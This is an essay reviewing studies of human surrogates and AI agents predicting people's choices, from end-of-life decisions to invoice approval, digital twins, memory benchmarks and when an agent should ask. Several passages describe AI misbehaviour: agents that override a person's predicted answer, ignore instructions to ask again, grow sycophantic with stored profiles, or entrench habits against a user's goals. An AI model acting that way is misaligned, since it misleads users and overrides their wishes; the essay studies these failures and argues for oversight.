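When patients are too ill to decide about their treatment, doctors often ask a relative, acting as a surrogate, what the patient would have chosen. To test how accurate surrogates are, researchers describe an imaginary illness to people who can still answer, ask whether they would want a certain treatment, and ask the surrogate to predict the reply. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of people. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time.

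Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate, and neither were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes. The 68 percent accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many of the patients wanted treatment. If 70 percent did, a surrogate who always predicted that the patient wanted treatment would have been more accurate than the average surrogate.

The review concluded that relatives' accuracy doesn't justify relying on them, but left open whether doing so benefits patients and families in other ways. A patient may want her husband to decide even if he guesses wrong a third of the time, and her wish gives him an authority that a more accurate stranger lacks.

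A surrogate can also predict the patient's choice correctly and then choose something else. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness with a burdensome treatment. If the treatment failed, the patient would be bedbound in one scenario and permanently unaware in the other. The chance of success fell from 90 percent to 10 percent in steps of ten, and at each step participants said whether they would accept the treatment. They did this once for themselves, once on behalf of their partner, and once to predict what their partner would choose.

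On average, people's predictions of their partner's choices were almost the same as the choices they made for themselves. They may have been projecting, which means assuming that their partner wanted what they would want. But couples may also have similar wishes, and Batteux and colleagues didn't compare the predictions with the partners' own answers. The evidence is clearer that people leaned towards keeping their partner alive, even against what they thought the partner wanted. They accepted treatment for their partner when its chance of success was about five percentage points lower than the minimum they thought the partner would accept.

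Couples who had discussed such decisions were more likely to feel they knew each other's wishes, and people who felt this were more confident that they had decided correctly. But neither the discussion nor the confidence made them more likely to follow their own predictions.

An AI agent could predict a person's answer but give a different one. If its developer has trained it to be careful with money, for example, it might predict that the person would approve an invoice and reject the invoice anyway. Someone who compared the agent's answers with the person's would see a mismatch but wouldn't know whether the prediction was wrong or the agent hadn't followed it. It therefore makes sense to record the agent's prediction and its answer separately.

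In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed helping surrogates with a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and past medical decisions. An earlier proposal would have predicted a patient's wishes from those of people with a similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that facts about other people are the wrong kind of reason for treating a patient in a certain way, even if they predict her wishes well. A personalised model partly answers this objection, because it draws on what the patient herself wrote and did. But most people's emails are about everyday matters, so the model has to infer their wishes about treatments such as ventilation from writing on other subjects. Studies of AI delegates in less serious matters give some idea of how hard that is.

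### Predicting which data people will share

An agent that books a flight may need a name, a date of birth and a card number, and few people want to approve each one separately. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could predict these decisions. They recruited 205 Americans online and showed each 20 tasks for an imaginary assistant, most of which required several pieces of data. For each piece, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. After either "once" choice, the assistant would have to ask again next time.

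For their final model, Wu and colleagues gave a language model the person's other decisions, along with facts such as age, education and attitude to privacy. They also added to its prompt the most confident guesses from a separate program that looked for participants who had made similar decisions. They hid a fifth of the tasks at a time and predicted those answers from the rest, until they had predicted every answer once.

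The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, it got 66.9 percent right, and with decisions from one to four tasks, it got 77.7 percent. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so always sharing would have matched their choices 69.3 percent of the time, more often than the model without any history. But always sharing would have disclosed everything that people wanted to keep private, while the model without history correctly predicted about 69 percent of the refusals and the final model about 85 percent.

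The model's accuracy varied widely between people and between kinds of data. It made no mistakes for 12.7 percent of the participants, but it was right only 49 percent of the time for one participant, who shared freely with travel and health tools but mostly refused finance and shopping requests. It was always right about hobbies and fitness goals but right only 59.1 percent of the time about payment details, where it refused 87.5 percent of the requests that people would have granted.

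The test also left out many of the participants' answers. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, and only from the 181 people who had given enough of them. When the assistant asked for data it needed, people chose "always" 33.8 percent of the time and "never" 10.7 percent of the time, on average. The remaining answers, more than half, told the assistant to ask again. An agent that predicts the next answer in those cases may well be right, but it ignores the person's instruction to ask.

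An agent that predicted people's answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. None of the participants shared exactly the data that the tasks required, and they overshared much more often than they withheld too much.

### Past choices and written instructions

Ana could tell her agent what she wants instead of letting it work this out from her file. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 Americans. Participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote a prompt explaining their preferences to an AI agent, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Afterwards they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents. An agent's decisions might determine a participant's bonus payment, so participants had a reason to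 write a good prompt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices. It got 74 percent right when given a participant's 13 earlier choices and 71 percent right when given the written prompt. With neither, it got 65 percent right, so most of its accuracy did not depend on information about the individual. Two well-chosen past choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did with the written prompt. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75 percent right.

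The prompts people wrote themselves probably did worse because people find their preferences hard to describe. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description from each participant's choices, an agent using that description got 73 percent right. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the prompts people wrote.

Some preferences are hard to put into words. Suppose Ana can have €30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of €40, and she takes the €30. Then, offered a 25 percent chance of €30 or a 20 percent chance of €40, she chooses the €40 option. Many people choose like this, although the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. The description "I prefer safe options" fits her first choice but not her second. Ellis and Huang's participants faced several sets of lotteries like these. Each additional reversal of this general kind was associated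 with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the prompt-based agent's accuracy, compared with 2.6 points for the agent that used past choices.

People were also bad at judging which method suited them. The agent with the choices did better for 46 percent of participants, the one with the prompt did better for 28 percent, and the rest tied. Each participant chose one of the two agents to make decisions for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent chose the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. A user who believes that her agent understands her may therefore be mistaken, even if she has thought about it.

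Three percentage points is a small difference, and it isn't the only consideration. A written prompt is an instruction, whereas past choices only support a prediction, and the two can conflict. For cases in which the two agents made different predictions, Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the choices and the prompt. Claude followed the prompt in 67 percent of its conflicting cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent of its own. If a vendor replaces the model behind Ana's agent, the change may also affect whether the agent follows her instructions or her habits, without anyone having decided that it should.

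### Digital twins

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's answers to a wide range of questions. They had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions about their personality, politics, reasoning and attitude to money, among other things. They then built a *digital twin* of each person, a language model with that person's answers in its prompt. They kept back 88 questions from the twins, taken from classic experiments on biased judgement and a survey about buying products at various prices.

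The twins scored 71.7 percent on those questions. When people answered them a second time, they matched their own earlier answers with a score of 81.7 percent, so the twins reached nearly 88 percent of that benchmark. But 88 percent overstates how close the twins came, because random answers scored 59.2 percent, which is already 72 percent of the benchmark. The twins still made a real gain over chance, covering 12.5 of the 22.5 points between random guessing and people's own consistency, or a bit more than half.

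The twins also differed from people in consistent ways. In one scenario, a vaccine prevents a flu that kills 10 percent of patients but itself kills 5 percent. About 45 percent of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins. In another test, people saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries are in the United Nations. The number influenced their estimates, but nearly all of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Knowing more than Ana makes an agent worse at predicting what she will say.

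*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies, registered in advance, that many of the same people later took part in. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms or whether they would share a certain article. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated *accuracy* and *correlation*. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others have twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

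| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model and all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers added just 0.014 to the accuracy the model achieved with no personal information, so the bottom accuracy figure alone doesn't show that the twins knew these people well. The improvement over demographic facts wasn't statistically significant. Personal answers helped more with correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people (0.20 squared).

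The two measures can give different results because one depends on how close each twin's answer is to the person's own, and the other on whether the twins' answers reflect the differences between people. Suppose Ana answers 2 and Ben answers 4. If both of their twins answer 3, each is off by one point and the difference between Ana and Ben is lost. If the twins answer 3 and 5 instead, each is still off by one point, but Ben's twin correctly gives the higher answer. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what kind of person will like a product. Ana's colleagues want her actual answer, so they need good results on both measures.

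Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance was 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal information and 0.252 from the people's own answers. This looks a lot like a surrogate's projection, except that the default answers are the model's instead of a spouse's. Twins also tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so an agent that works well for the managers who test it may work less well for other employees.

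Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the earlier test on the 2,058 people with other models and got accuracies from 67.8 to 72.0 percent. They also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with the people's own. Across different people answering the same question, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The correlations were much higher across one person's answers to several questions, but a twin can do well on that comparison by predicting that a person will prefer the options nearly everyone prefers. Similarly, an agent could predict that Ana is more likely to approve the electricity bill than a stranger's invoice without having learned anything about her.

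A low average error can hide poor predictions for particular people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as if they were the author of the posts. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of the 125 people were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that gave nearly everyone a high score would do well on average. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 on openness without seeing any posts.

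Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling a set of predictions among the people they describe does not change the average. The shuffled predictions would look just as realistic but contain no information about who gave which answer. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average experimental results while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average.

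Ana's company could use this idea to test her agent by running it on the same invoices with her records, with Ben's records, and with no records. If the agent matches Ana's decisions on 95 percent of the invoices when given her records and 94 percent when given Ben's, it is mostly predicting what any competent reviewer would do. That may be good enough for paying suppliers, but calling the result Ana's view would be misleading.

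Most of these studies used models that are now old. Peng and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Di Cursi and colleagues used older models. Newer models may do better, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any of their setups was 0.23. Wang and colleagues found that newer models did better on some measures, but not reliably enough to let researchers survey fewer people.

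The studies differ greatly in how much the person's own answers helped:

| Study | What the delegate predicted | Accuracy without the person's earlier answers | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Data permissions | 66.9% | 85.1% |
| Ellis and Huang | Choices between lotteries | 65% | 74% |
| Peng and colleagues | Outcomes in 19 new studies | 73.4% | 74.8% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Peng and colleagues gave partial credit and Wu and colleagues' model had some demographic facts even without a history. Still, a plausible explanation for the pattern is how closely the new questions resembled the ones people had already answered. The hidden permission requests were much like the visible ones, and people answered all of them in one sitting. The new lotteries also resembled the old ones, but the digital twins had to predict opinions on hiring algorithms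 from personality tests and price surveys. Ana's agent is in a similar position to the permission model when it sees another invoice from the printers, but is closer to a digital twin when a drone company bills her for the first time.

### When the agent always picks the likeliest answer

Suppose Ana's colleagues often invite her to lunch and she accepts one invitation in five, depending on her mood. An agent that can't predict her mood will match her answers most often by declining every invitation. It will be right 80 percent of the time, but she will never have lunch with them. An agent that accepted one in five at random would let her have lunch with them about as often as she does now, but it would match her answers only 68 percent of the time. Scoring each answer separately therefore favours the agent that would change her life more.

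In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two pages for each of 1,000 Facebook users. The user already followed both pages, but the model's choices were still more popular and covered a narrower range of topics than random picks from the same pairs. A personalised agent, which had a description of the user, favoured popular pages less than a generic agent did but narrowed the range of topics more. Most of these effects were small.

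The second study had a better comparison, because 348 people chose films, books and podcasts for themselves from lists of 150. A generic agent chose much more popular items than they did. A personalised agent, which used a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, chose less popular items than the person did. Its choices covered about as many genres as the person's own, but were more similar to each other, as measured from the items' descriptions.

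The personalised agents in the second study made people's choices more distinctive rather than less, but often for the wrong people. Participants with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents, though agents that saw a person's earlier picks in the same category did better at this. An agent could give Ana obscure podcasts because it treats obscure choices as personalised, when she would have been happy with popular ones.

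Matz and colleagues also found that agents narrowed people's choices more when picking items one at a time than when picking a whole set at once. Most reviews arrive one at a time. The narrowing matters little for invoices, since nobody needs variety in the bills they pay, but it matters for invitations, reading lists and comments on colleagues' work.

### Judging research proposals

A delegate with plenty of knowledge can still do badly on reviews that call for expert judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answers came from experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The test kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Human experts would agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77 percent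 of the time, while the best model at the time, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models few resources, too little for either to form a considered opinion. As with the annotator tests, a model that matched the group might still fail to predict a particular reviewer.

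### When the agent should ask

None of these delegates has to answer every question. An agent that abstains when it is unsure will make fewer mistakes, but it takes up more of the person's time. A simple rule balances the two. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's answer differs from the one the person would give, *L* the cost of such an error, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should answer only if

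*p* × *L* < *c*

which is the same as *p* < *c*/*L*. If asking Ana costs €2 of her time and an error costs €40, the agent should answer only when it has less than a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

In the permission study, accuracy rose from 85.1 to 94.4 percent when Wu and colleagues kept only the predictions in which the model reported a confidence of about 0.91 or more. But only 25.9 percent of the requests met that threshold. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would answer 259, with about 15 errors, and the person would have to answer the other 741. If the model answered all 1,000, it would make 149 errors.

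Whether the threshold is worth using depends on what errors cost. Suppose it costs €1 to ask about a request:

| Cost of an error | Model answers everything | Model answers only when confident | Person answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €745 | €814 | €1,000 |
| €10 | €1,490 | €886 | €1,000 |
| €20 | €2,980 | €1,031 | €1,000 |

Each option is the best in one of the three rows. On the requests that the threshold excludes, the model is wrong about 18 percent of the time, so it should answer them only if an error is less than about 5.5 times as bad as asking. On the requests that meet the threshold, it is wrong 5.6 percent of the time, so it should leave them to the person if an error is more than about 18 times as bad as asking. A threshold of 0.91 is therefore useful only if an error is between about 5.5 and 18 times as bad as asking. People may well consider a leaked Social Security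 number more than 18 times as bad as a moment's interruption.

The table treats all errors alike, but sharing something private usually does more harm than withholding something harmless. An agent can allow for this by using a different threshold for each answer. In the invoice test, the careful agent approved 936 invoices, 6 of them wrongly, and rejected 64, 40 of them wrongly. A wrong approval cost €400 and a wrong rejection €10. If interrupting Ana costs €5, the agent should approve invoices without asking her, because the expected cost of an approval is 6/936 × €400, or about €2.56. It should ask her before rejecting one, because the expected cost of a rejection is 40/64 × €10, or €6.25. Over the year, errors and questions would cost €2,720, slightly less than the €2,800 for letting the agent answer everything. If a wrong rejection cost €300, asking her about those 64 invoices would reduce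 the total from €14,400 to the same €2,720.

These calculations use the average error rate for all approvals, but a bill from a new supplier is riskier than the monthly electricity bill. The agent needs to estimate the chance of error on each invoice, and somebody has to check those estimates. A confident prediction can still be wrong, as it was for some surrogates who felt sure of their partner's wishes. If the agent reports 95 percent confidence on 200 invoices, it should match Ana on about 190 of them. Statisticians call an agent that passes this test at every level of confidence *calibrated*.

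When the stakes are high enough, it becomes impossible to check whether the agent is accurate enough to answer for the person. If wrongly approving the roof repair could lose the company the full €12,000, the agent may answer only if its chance of error is below 5/12,000, or about 0.04 percent. By the rule of three, establishing that would take roughly 7,200 similar invoices without a mistake. No company has that many roof repairs, so the agent should ask even if no company rule requires it.

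The cost of asking, *c*, also changes during the day. While Ana is on the plane, the agent would have to wait until four o'clock for her answer. If a supplier adds a €50 late fee at noon, *c* rises from €5 to €55, and the agent could accept nearly a 14 percent chance of a €400 error. When Ana lands, the agent should go back to asking. The cost can also be negative if Ana wants to be asked, as participants in the permission study did when they told the assistant to check with them next time. The agent should then ask her even if it is almost certain of the answer.

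Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley gave a formal argument for deferring to people in their *off-switch game* of 2016. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for doing nothing. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[*U*] and 0, where E stands for the expected value. If it waits for someone who knows what she wants, it can expect E[max(*U*, 0)], because she will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it otherwise. Waiting is never worse:

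E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose Ana's agent is considering a purchase that has a 70 percent chance of being worth €40 to her and a 30 percent chance of costing her €60. If the agent buys without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × €40 − 0.3 × €60 = €10. If it asks, Ana will allow the purchase only when it is good for her, so the expected value is 0.7 × €40 = €28. Asking gains €18, which is the 30 percent chance of an error times its €60 cost. Asking is free in the basic game, but if it has a cost, the agent should ask whenever that cost is below €18.

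The result also depends on Ana knowing what is good for her. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the purchase is good or bad, the expected value of asking falls to 28 − 46*e* euros. Asking is then better than buying straight away only if *e* is less than about 39 percent.

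## Asking the same person twice, and what a stored answer misses

If Ana saw the same invoice again next month, she might answer differently. Studies of delegates usually treat the person's own answer as fixed, though, and count any different answer from the delegate as an error. Researchers can check whether a person's answers change by asking them about the same item twice. How closely the two answers match is the person's *test-retest reliability*.

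### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually one to five weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper by someone else in the researcher's field. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but nobody had told the researchers it would be repeated. They scored every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10.

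The overall marks for the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.586, where 1 means identical marks and 0 means the first mark doesn't help predict the second. A researcher's two marks would have to differ by about 4.4 points for us to be confident that the gap was more than ordinary variation. If a researcher gave an idea a 5 in March and an 8 in April, their opinion of it may not have improved.

The average mark rose by 0.44 points, which isn't statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, which left out three people as outliers and reported on 57, found a significant rise of 0.61. The latest version keeps all 63 and compares eight ways of handling outliers, only one of which makes the rise significant. There is much stronger evidence that individual researchers gave inconsistent marks than that they became more generous as a group, though the paper's title still refers to drift.

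Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each criterion counted towards the overall mark, and found no significant change between rounds. The estimates are group averages, so individuals could have shifted in opposite directions. If the result holds for individuals, a delegate might do better to store how a person weighs the criteria than the marks she gave.

Between rounds, the team fitted the AI system's scoring to the first-round ratings and used it to choose six ideas for each person from the same pool of 100. The new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which would have looked like an improvement without the repeated idea. That idea's score rose by 0.44 points, although nobody had improved it. After the team subtracted each person's own shift on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The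 interval includes gains as well as losses, so the result doesn't prove that the fitting was useless.

Ana's company could make the same mistake. If she agrees with the agent more often after an update, the agent may have improved or she may have become more lenient. Slipping a few of last year's invoices into each test would help the company tell which.

### How well the best possible delegate could do

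Even a delegate that knew Ana perfectly would sometimes fail to match her if she wavers. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a certain invoice with probability *q*, and otherwise gives the opposite one, depending on how tired she is. A delegate that always gives her usual answer will match her with probability *q*. No delegate can do better unless it also knows how tired she is. If the company asks Ana twice instead, her two answers match with probability

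*r* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

When *q* is 0.8, the delegate matches her 80 percent of the time, but she matches herself only 68 percent of the time. A delegate can therefore agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself, because its answers don't waver. The ceiling is *q*, which the company can calculate from the retest rate:

*q* = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

When some invoices are clear and others borderline, the true ceiling is at or below the figure this formula gives for the average retest rate. In the digital-twin study, people's score against their own earlier answers was also a retest rate, so a very good twin could in principle beat it.

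A similar limit applies to marks on a scale. Suppose each mark *X* is the sum of a steady opinion *T* and an unrelated passing error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in marks that comes from steady opinions, Var(*T*)/Var(*X*). A delegate that reproduced every steady opinion exactly would correlate with the actual marks at √reliability. For the Duke researchers, that is √0.586, or about 0.77.

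Now suppose that out of 1,000 invoices, Ana would always approve 958, always reject 18, and decide the other 24 as if by tossing a coin. She would still reject about 30 a year. An agent that approved all 24 borderline invoices would miss about 12 of her rejections. An agent that rejected all 24 would miss none, but would reject about 12 that she would have approved. Either way, the agent would disagree with Ana about 12 times, as often as she would disagree with herself if she reviewed the same invoices twice. It can avoid these disagreements only by sending her the 24 invoices and using her decisions.

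### Wavering or a change of mind

Ana's two answers can differ because she is wavering, and would give a mixture of answers if asked ten times today, or because she has changed her mind. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell which, but repeating the question at different intervals can help. Wavering causes about as much disagreement after a week as after a year, whereas changes of mind accumulate. If 4 percent of Ana's answers differ after a week and 10 percent after six months, most of the increase is probably real change.

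Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many children they supported, how much they drank and how long they had waited. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

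The team also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person had changed how much importance they gave each fact. For 55 people, the models stayed fairly stable but the answers to repeated cases did not, so they seem to have been wavering around a settled view. Another 153 were relatively unstable on both measures. Models trained on an individual's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for this group also got worse as the training data got older.

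Even with this much data, it was hard to tell why people had changed. Some relied on fewer facts in later sessions, and Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered to them or may just have been tired. A delegate should adopt the change in the first case but not in the second.

Wavering and a change of mind also call for conflicting remedies. If Ana is wavering, her agent should average many past answers and give the latest little weight, but if she has changed her mind, it should rely on the latest and drop the old ones. Briefly asking her why when she departs from her usual practice would often show which it is. A reply like "They've started leaving boxes in the rain" is a reason to treat the next invoice differently, while "I was in a hurry" is not.

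For invoices, the company might prefer the agent's consistent answer to Ana's answer on a bad day. That preference is harder to justify when the decision is Ana's to make. If she usually declines karaoke but feels like going tonight, her answer tonight is the one that counts.

### Treatment preferences recorded in advance

When patients write down which treatments they would want, they store an answer for a time when they may be unable to give one. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that recorded the goals or preferences of seriously ill patients at least twice, covering 5,711 people. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Earlier reviews that found preferences to be stable drew on studies that recorded them only twice, a short time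 apart. Among the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher with each extra round of questions.

Some of that rise may come from wavering, because the review counts anyone who ever gave a different answer. If a patient gives her usual answer 90 percent of the time, the chance that her answers aren't all the same is 18 percent over two interviews and 52 percent over seven. Longer follow-up wasn't clearly associated with more change, which also fits wavering, though 15 studies are too few to settle the matter. But several studies linked changes to patients' health, mood or understanding of their prognosis. In one, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home.

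Some preferences are steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80 percent gave stable ratings to the importance of being comfortable, staying independent and three other aims, but only 61 percent rated extending life consistently. A decision about a ventilator may depend on that preference, so relatives who try to predict such choices are trying to predict answers that some patients wouldn't repeat.

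Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of relying on what the patient once wrote. This is good advice when the patient can still speak, but an old document may be the best evidence anyone has when she can't.

### Whether an AI system's memory keeps up

Early tests of AI memory, such as LoCoMo in 2024, mostly checked whether a system could find a fact in a long conversation. But users also correct and withdraw things they have said, as *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out, and their preferences change without them saying so.

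*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 imaginary users. One user, who runs a restaurant, likes encouragement in the form of stories. After several upheavals, including a fire at the restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model has to choose the best of five replies, one of which is a story.

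The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Scores were low partly because the team kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. The failure to update was smaller, with models scoring on average 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they chose wrongly, they picked the old preference 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if errors were spread evenly.

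A further test gave 200 of the questions to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. With only the relevant conversations, they got 27 and 58 percent right, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. So even when the models had the right conversations, they often failed to infer the change.

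Searching the history for similar text cut Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52 percent to between 40 and 43 percent. A search for how someone likes to be encouraged is unlikely to return a conversation about a fire, even if the fire changed that preference.

Not every big event changes a person's tastes. Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5 percent of the events. Some of those changes were probably ordinary wavering, since the estimate doesn't subtract how much ratings move when nothing happens. An agent that learns of a fire or a new job should therefore ask the person whether the old preferences still hold, especially since a one-sentence answer can help so much.

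A preference can also be current but not apply to the situation. Ana still wants delivery notes from the printers, but there is nothing to deliver when their bill is for designing a logo. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations, built much like the paired invoices that Ana's company could use. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

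When eight recent models chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations in a pair right 24 to 66 percent of the time. When they wrote their own replies, both were suitable in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of the pairs that the team scored. The usual mistake was to apply the preference in both situations. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn when choosing from the prepared replies, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

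Another AI model graded the written replies, and Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a reply hedged between two options. A user might have found some of the hedged replies helpful, but a delegate that answers for an absent person has to choose an option or abstain. Approving or rejecting an invoice is more like choosing a prepared reply, while commenting on a draft is more like writing one. If the results also hold for reviews, Ana's agent may recognise that the logo needs no delivery note and still ask for one in its comments.

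Telling the models that a true preference may not apply helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra wrote two suitable replies for 26.8 percent of pairs, up from 17.9 percent. But when choosing from prepared replies, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

Better search is unlikely to solve this problem either, since the preference is on topic in both situations. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that some systems retrieve memories irrelevant to the question, which the model then works into its answer. According to *PersistBench* (2026), many products put every saved memory into every prompt, so something from one part of a person's life can affect answers about another. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether systems hold back memories that are sensitive, out of date or removed by the user.

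### Stored profiles and agreeableness

Language models tend to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. Memory seems to make it worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with three memory systems than with models that simply read the earlier chats. Extracting memories from the chats added substantially to it. This may be because a summary keeps an opinion but drops the doubts around it. "The printers seem reliable, but I haven't checked lately" could become "Ana trusts the printers".

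*OP-Bench* likewise found that memory pushed models towards sycophantic language, while their replies without memory were more neutral and factual. A model may be responding to this user's views, or it may become more agreeable whenever it has a profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to tell which, by asking the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a very different person's profile. If the other person's profile increases agreement just as much, the effect has little to do with knowing the user.

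An agent can agree with Ana's stored opinions and still reach a different judgement from hers. Suppose the printers charge €400 more than their quote. Ana would compare the two figures and reject the bill, whatever she once said about the printers. An agent that approved the bill because she trusts them would be wrong both to approve it and to think she would.

### Habits, goals and yesterday's preferences

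An agent can predict a person's current answers correctly and still work against what she wants, as it would if it carried on Ana's grudge against the courier. Frazier and Joseph (2025) give another example in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*. An agent notices that its user goes to the local pub after days with more than three hours of meetings, and starts reserving a table whenever the calendar is full, even though the user wants to cut back on drinking.

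The agent may also strengthen the habit by making the next visit more likely. On a wet Tuesday, a user who might have gone straight home may go out because the agent has booked a table. The agent then records that visit as further evidence of the habit.

This doesn't mean stated goals should always take priority. The user may have mentioned wanting to drink less only once, in January, and may care a great deal about seeing friends at the pub. The agent could ask, but Frazier and Joseph warn that asking users what to remember after every prompt would be so tedious that they might abandon the agent or agree to everything, as many people do with cookies. A single question when a habit and a goal conflict would be much less tedious.

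In a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, argues more broadly that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can lock them into being that person. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that each person has competing interests. A finance chief preparing for an earnings call may want to challenge every assumption, but at midnight the same person wants seventeen open decisions dealt with. An agent told to "clear the queue" acts on what the finance chief wanted at midnight.

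Schrage's case is theoretical, but it is easy to imagine such a lock-in. Suppose Ana turned down evening events for two years while her son was small, and her agent now declines them for her. Her son is older and she would like to go, but she never sees the invitations, and after a while her colleagues stop sending them. Her file doesn't show the change because nobody has asked her. The company could catch this by using the Duke team's method and asking Ana some questions again, however confident the agent is. Showing her one invitation in ten would be enough to start with.

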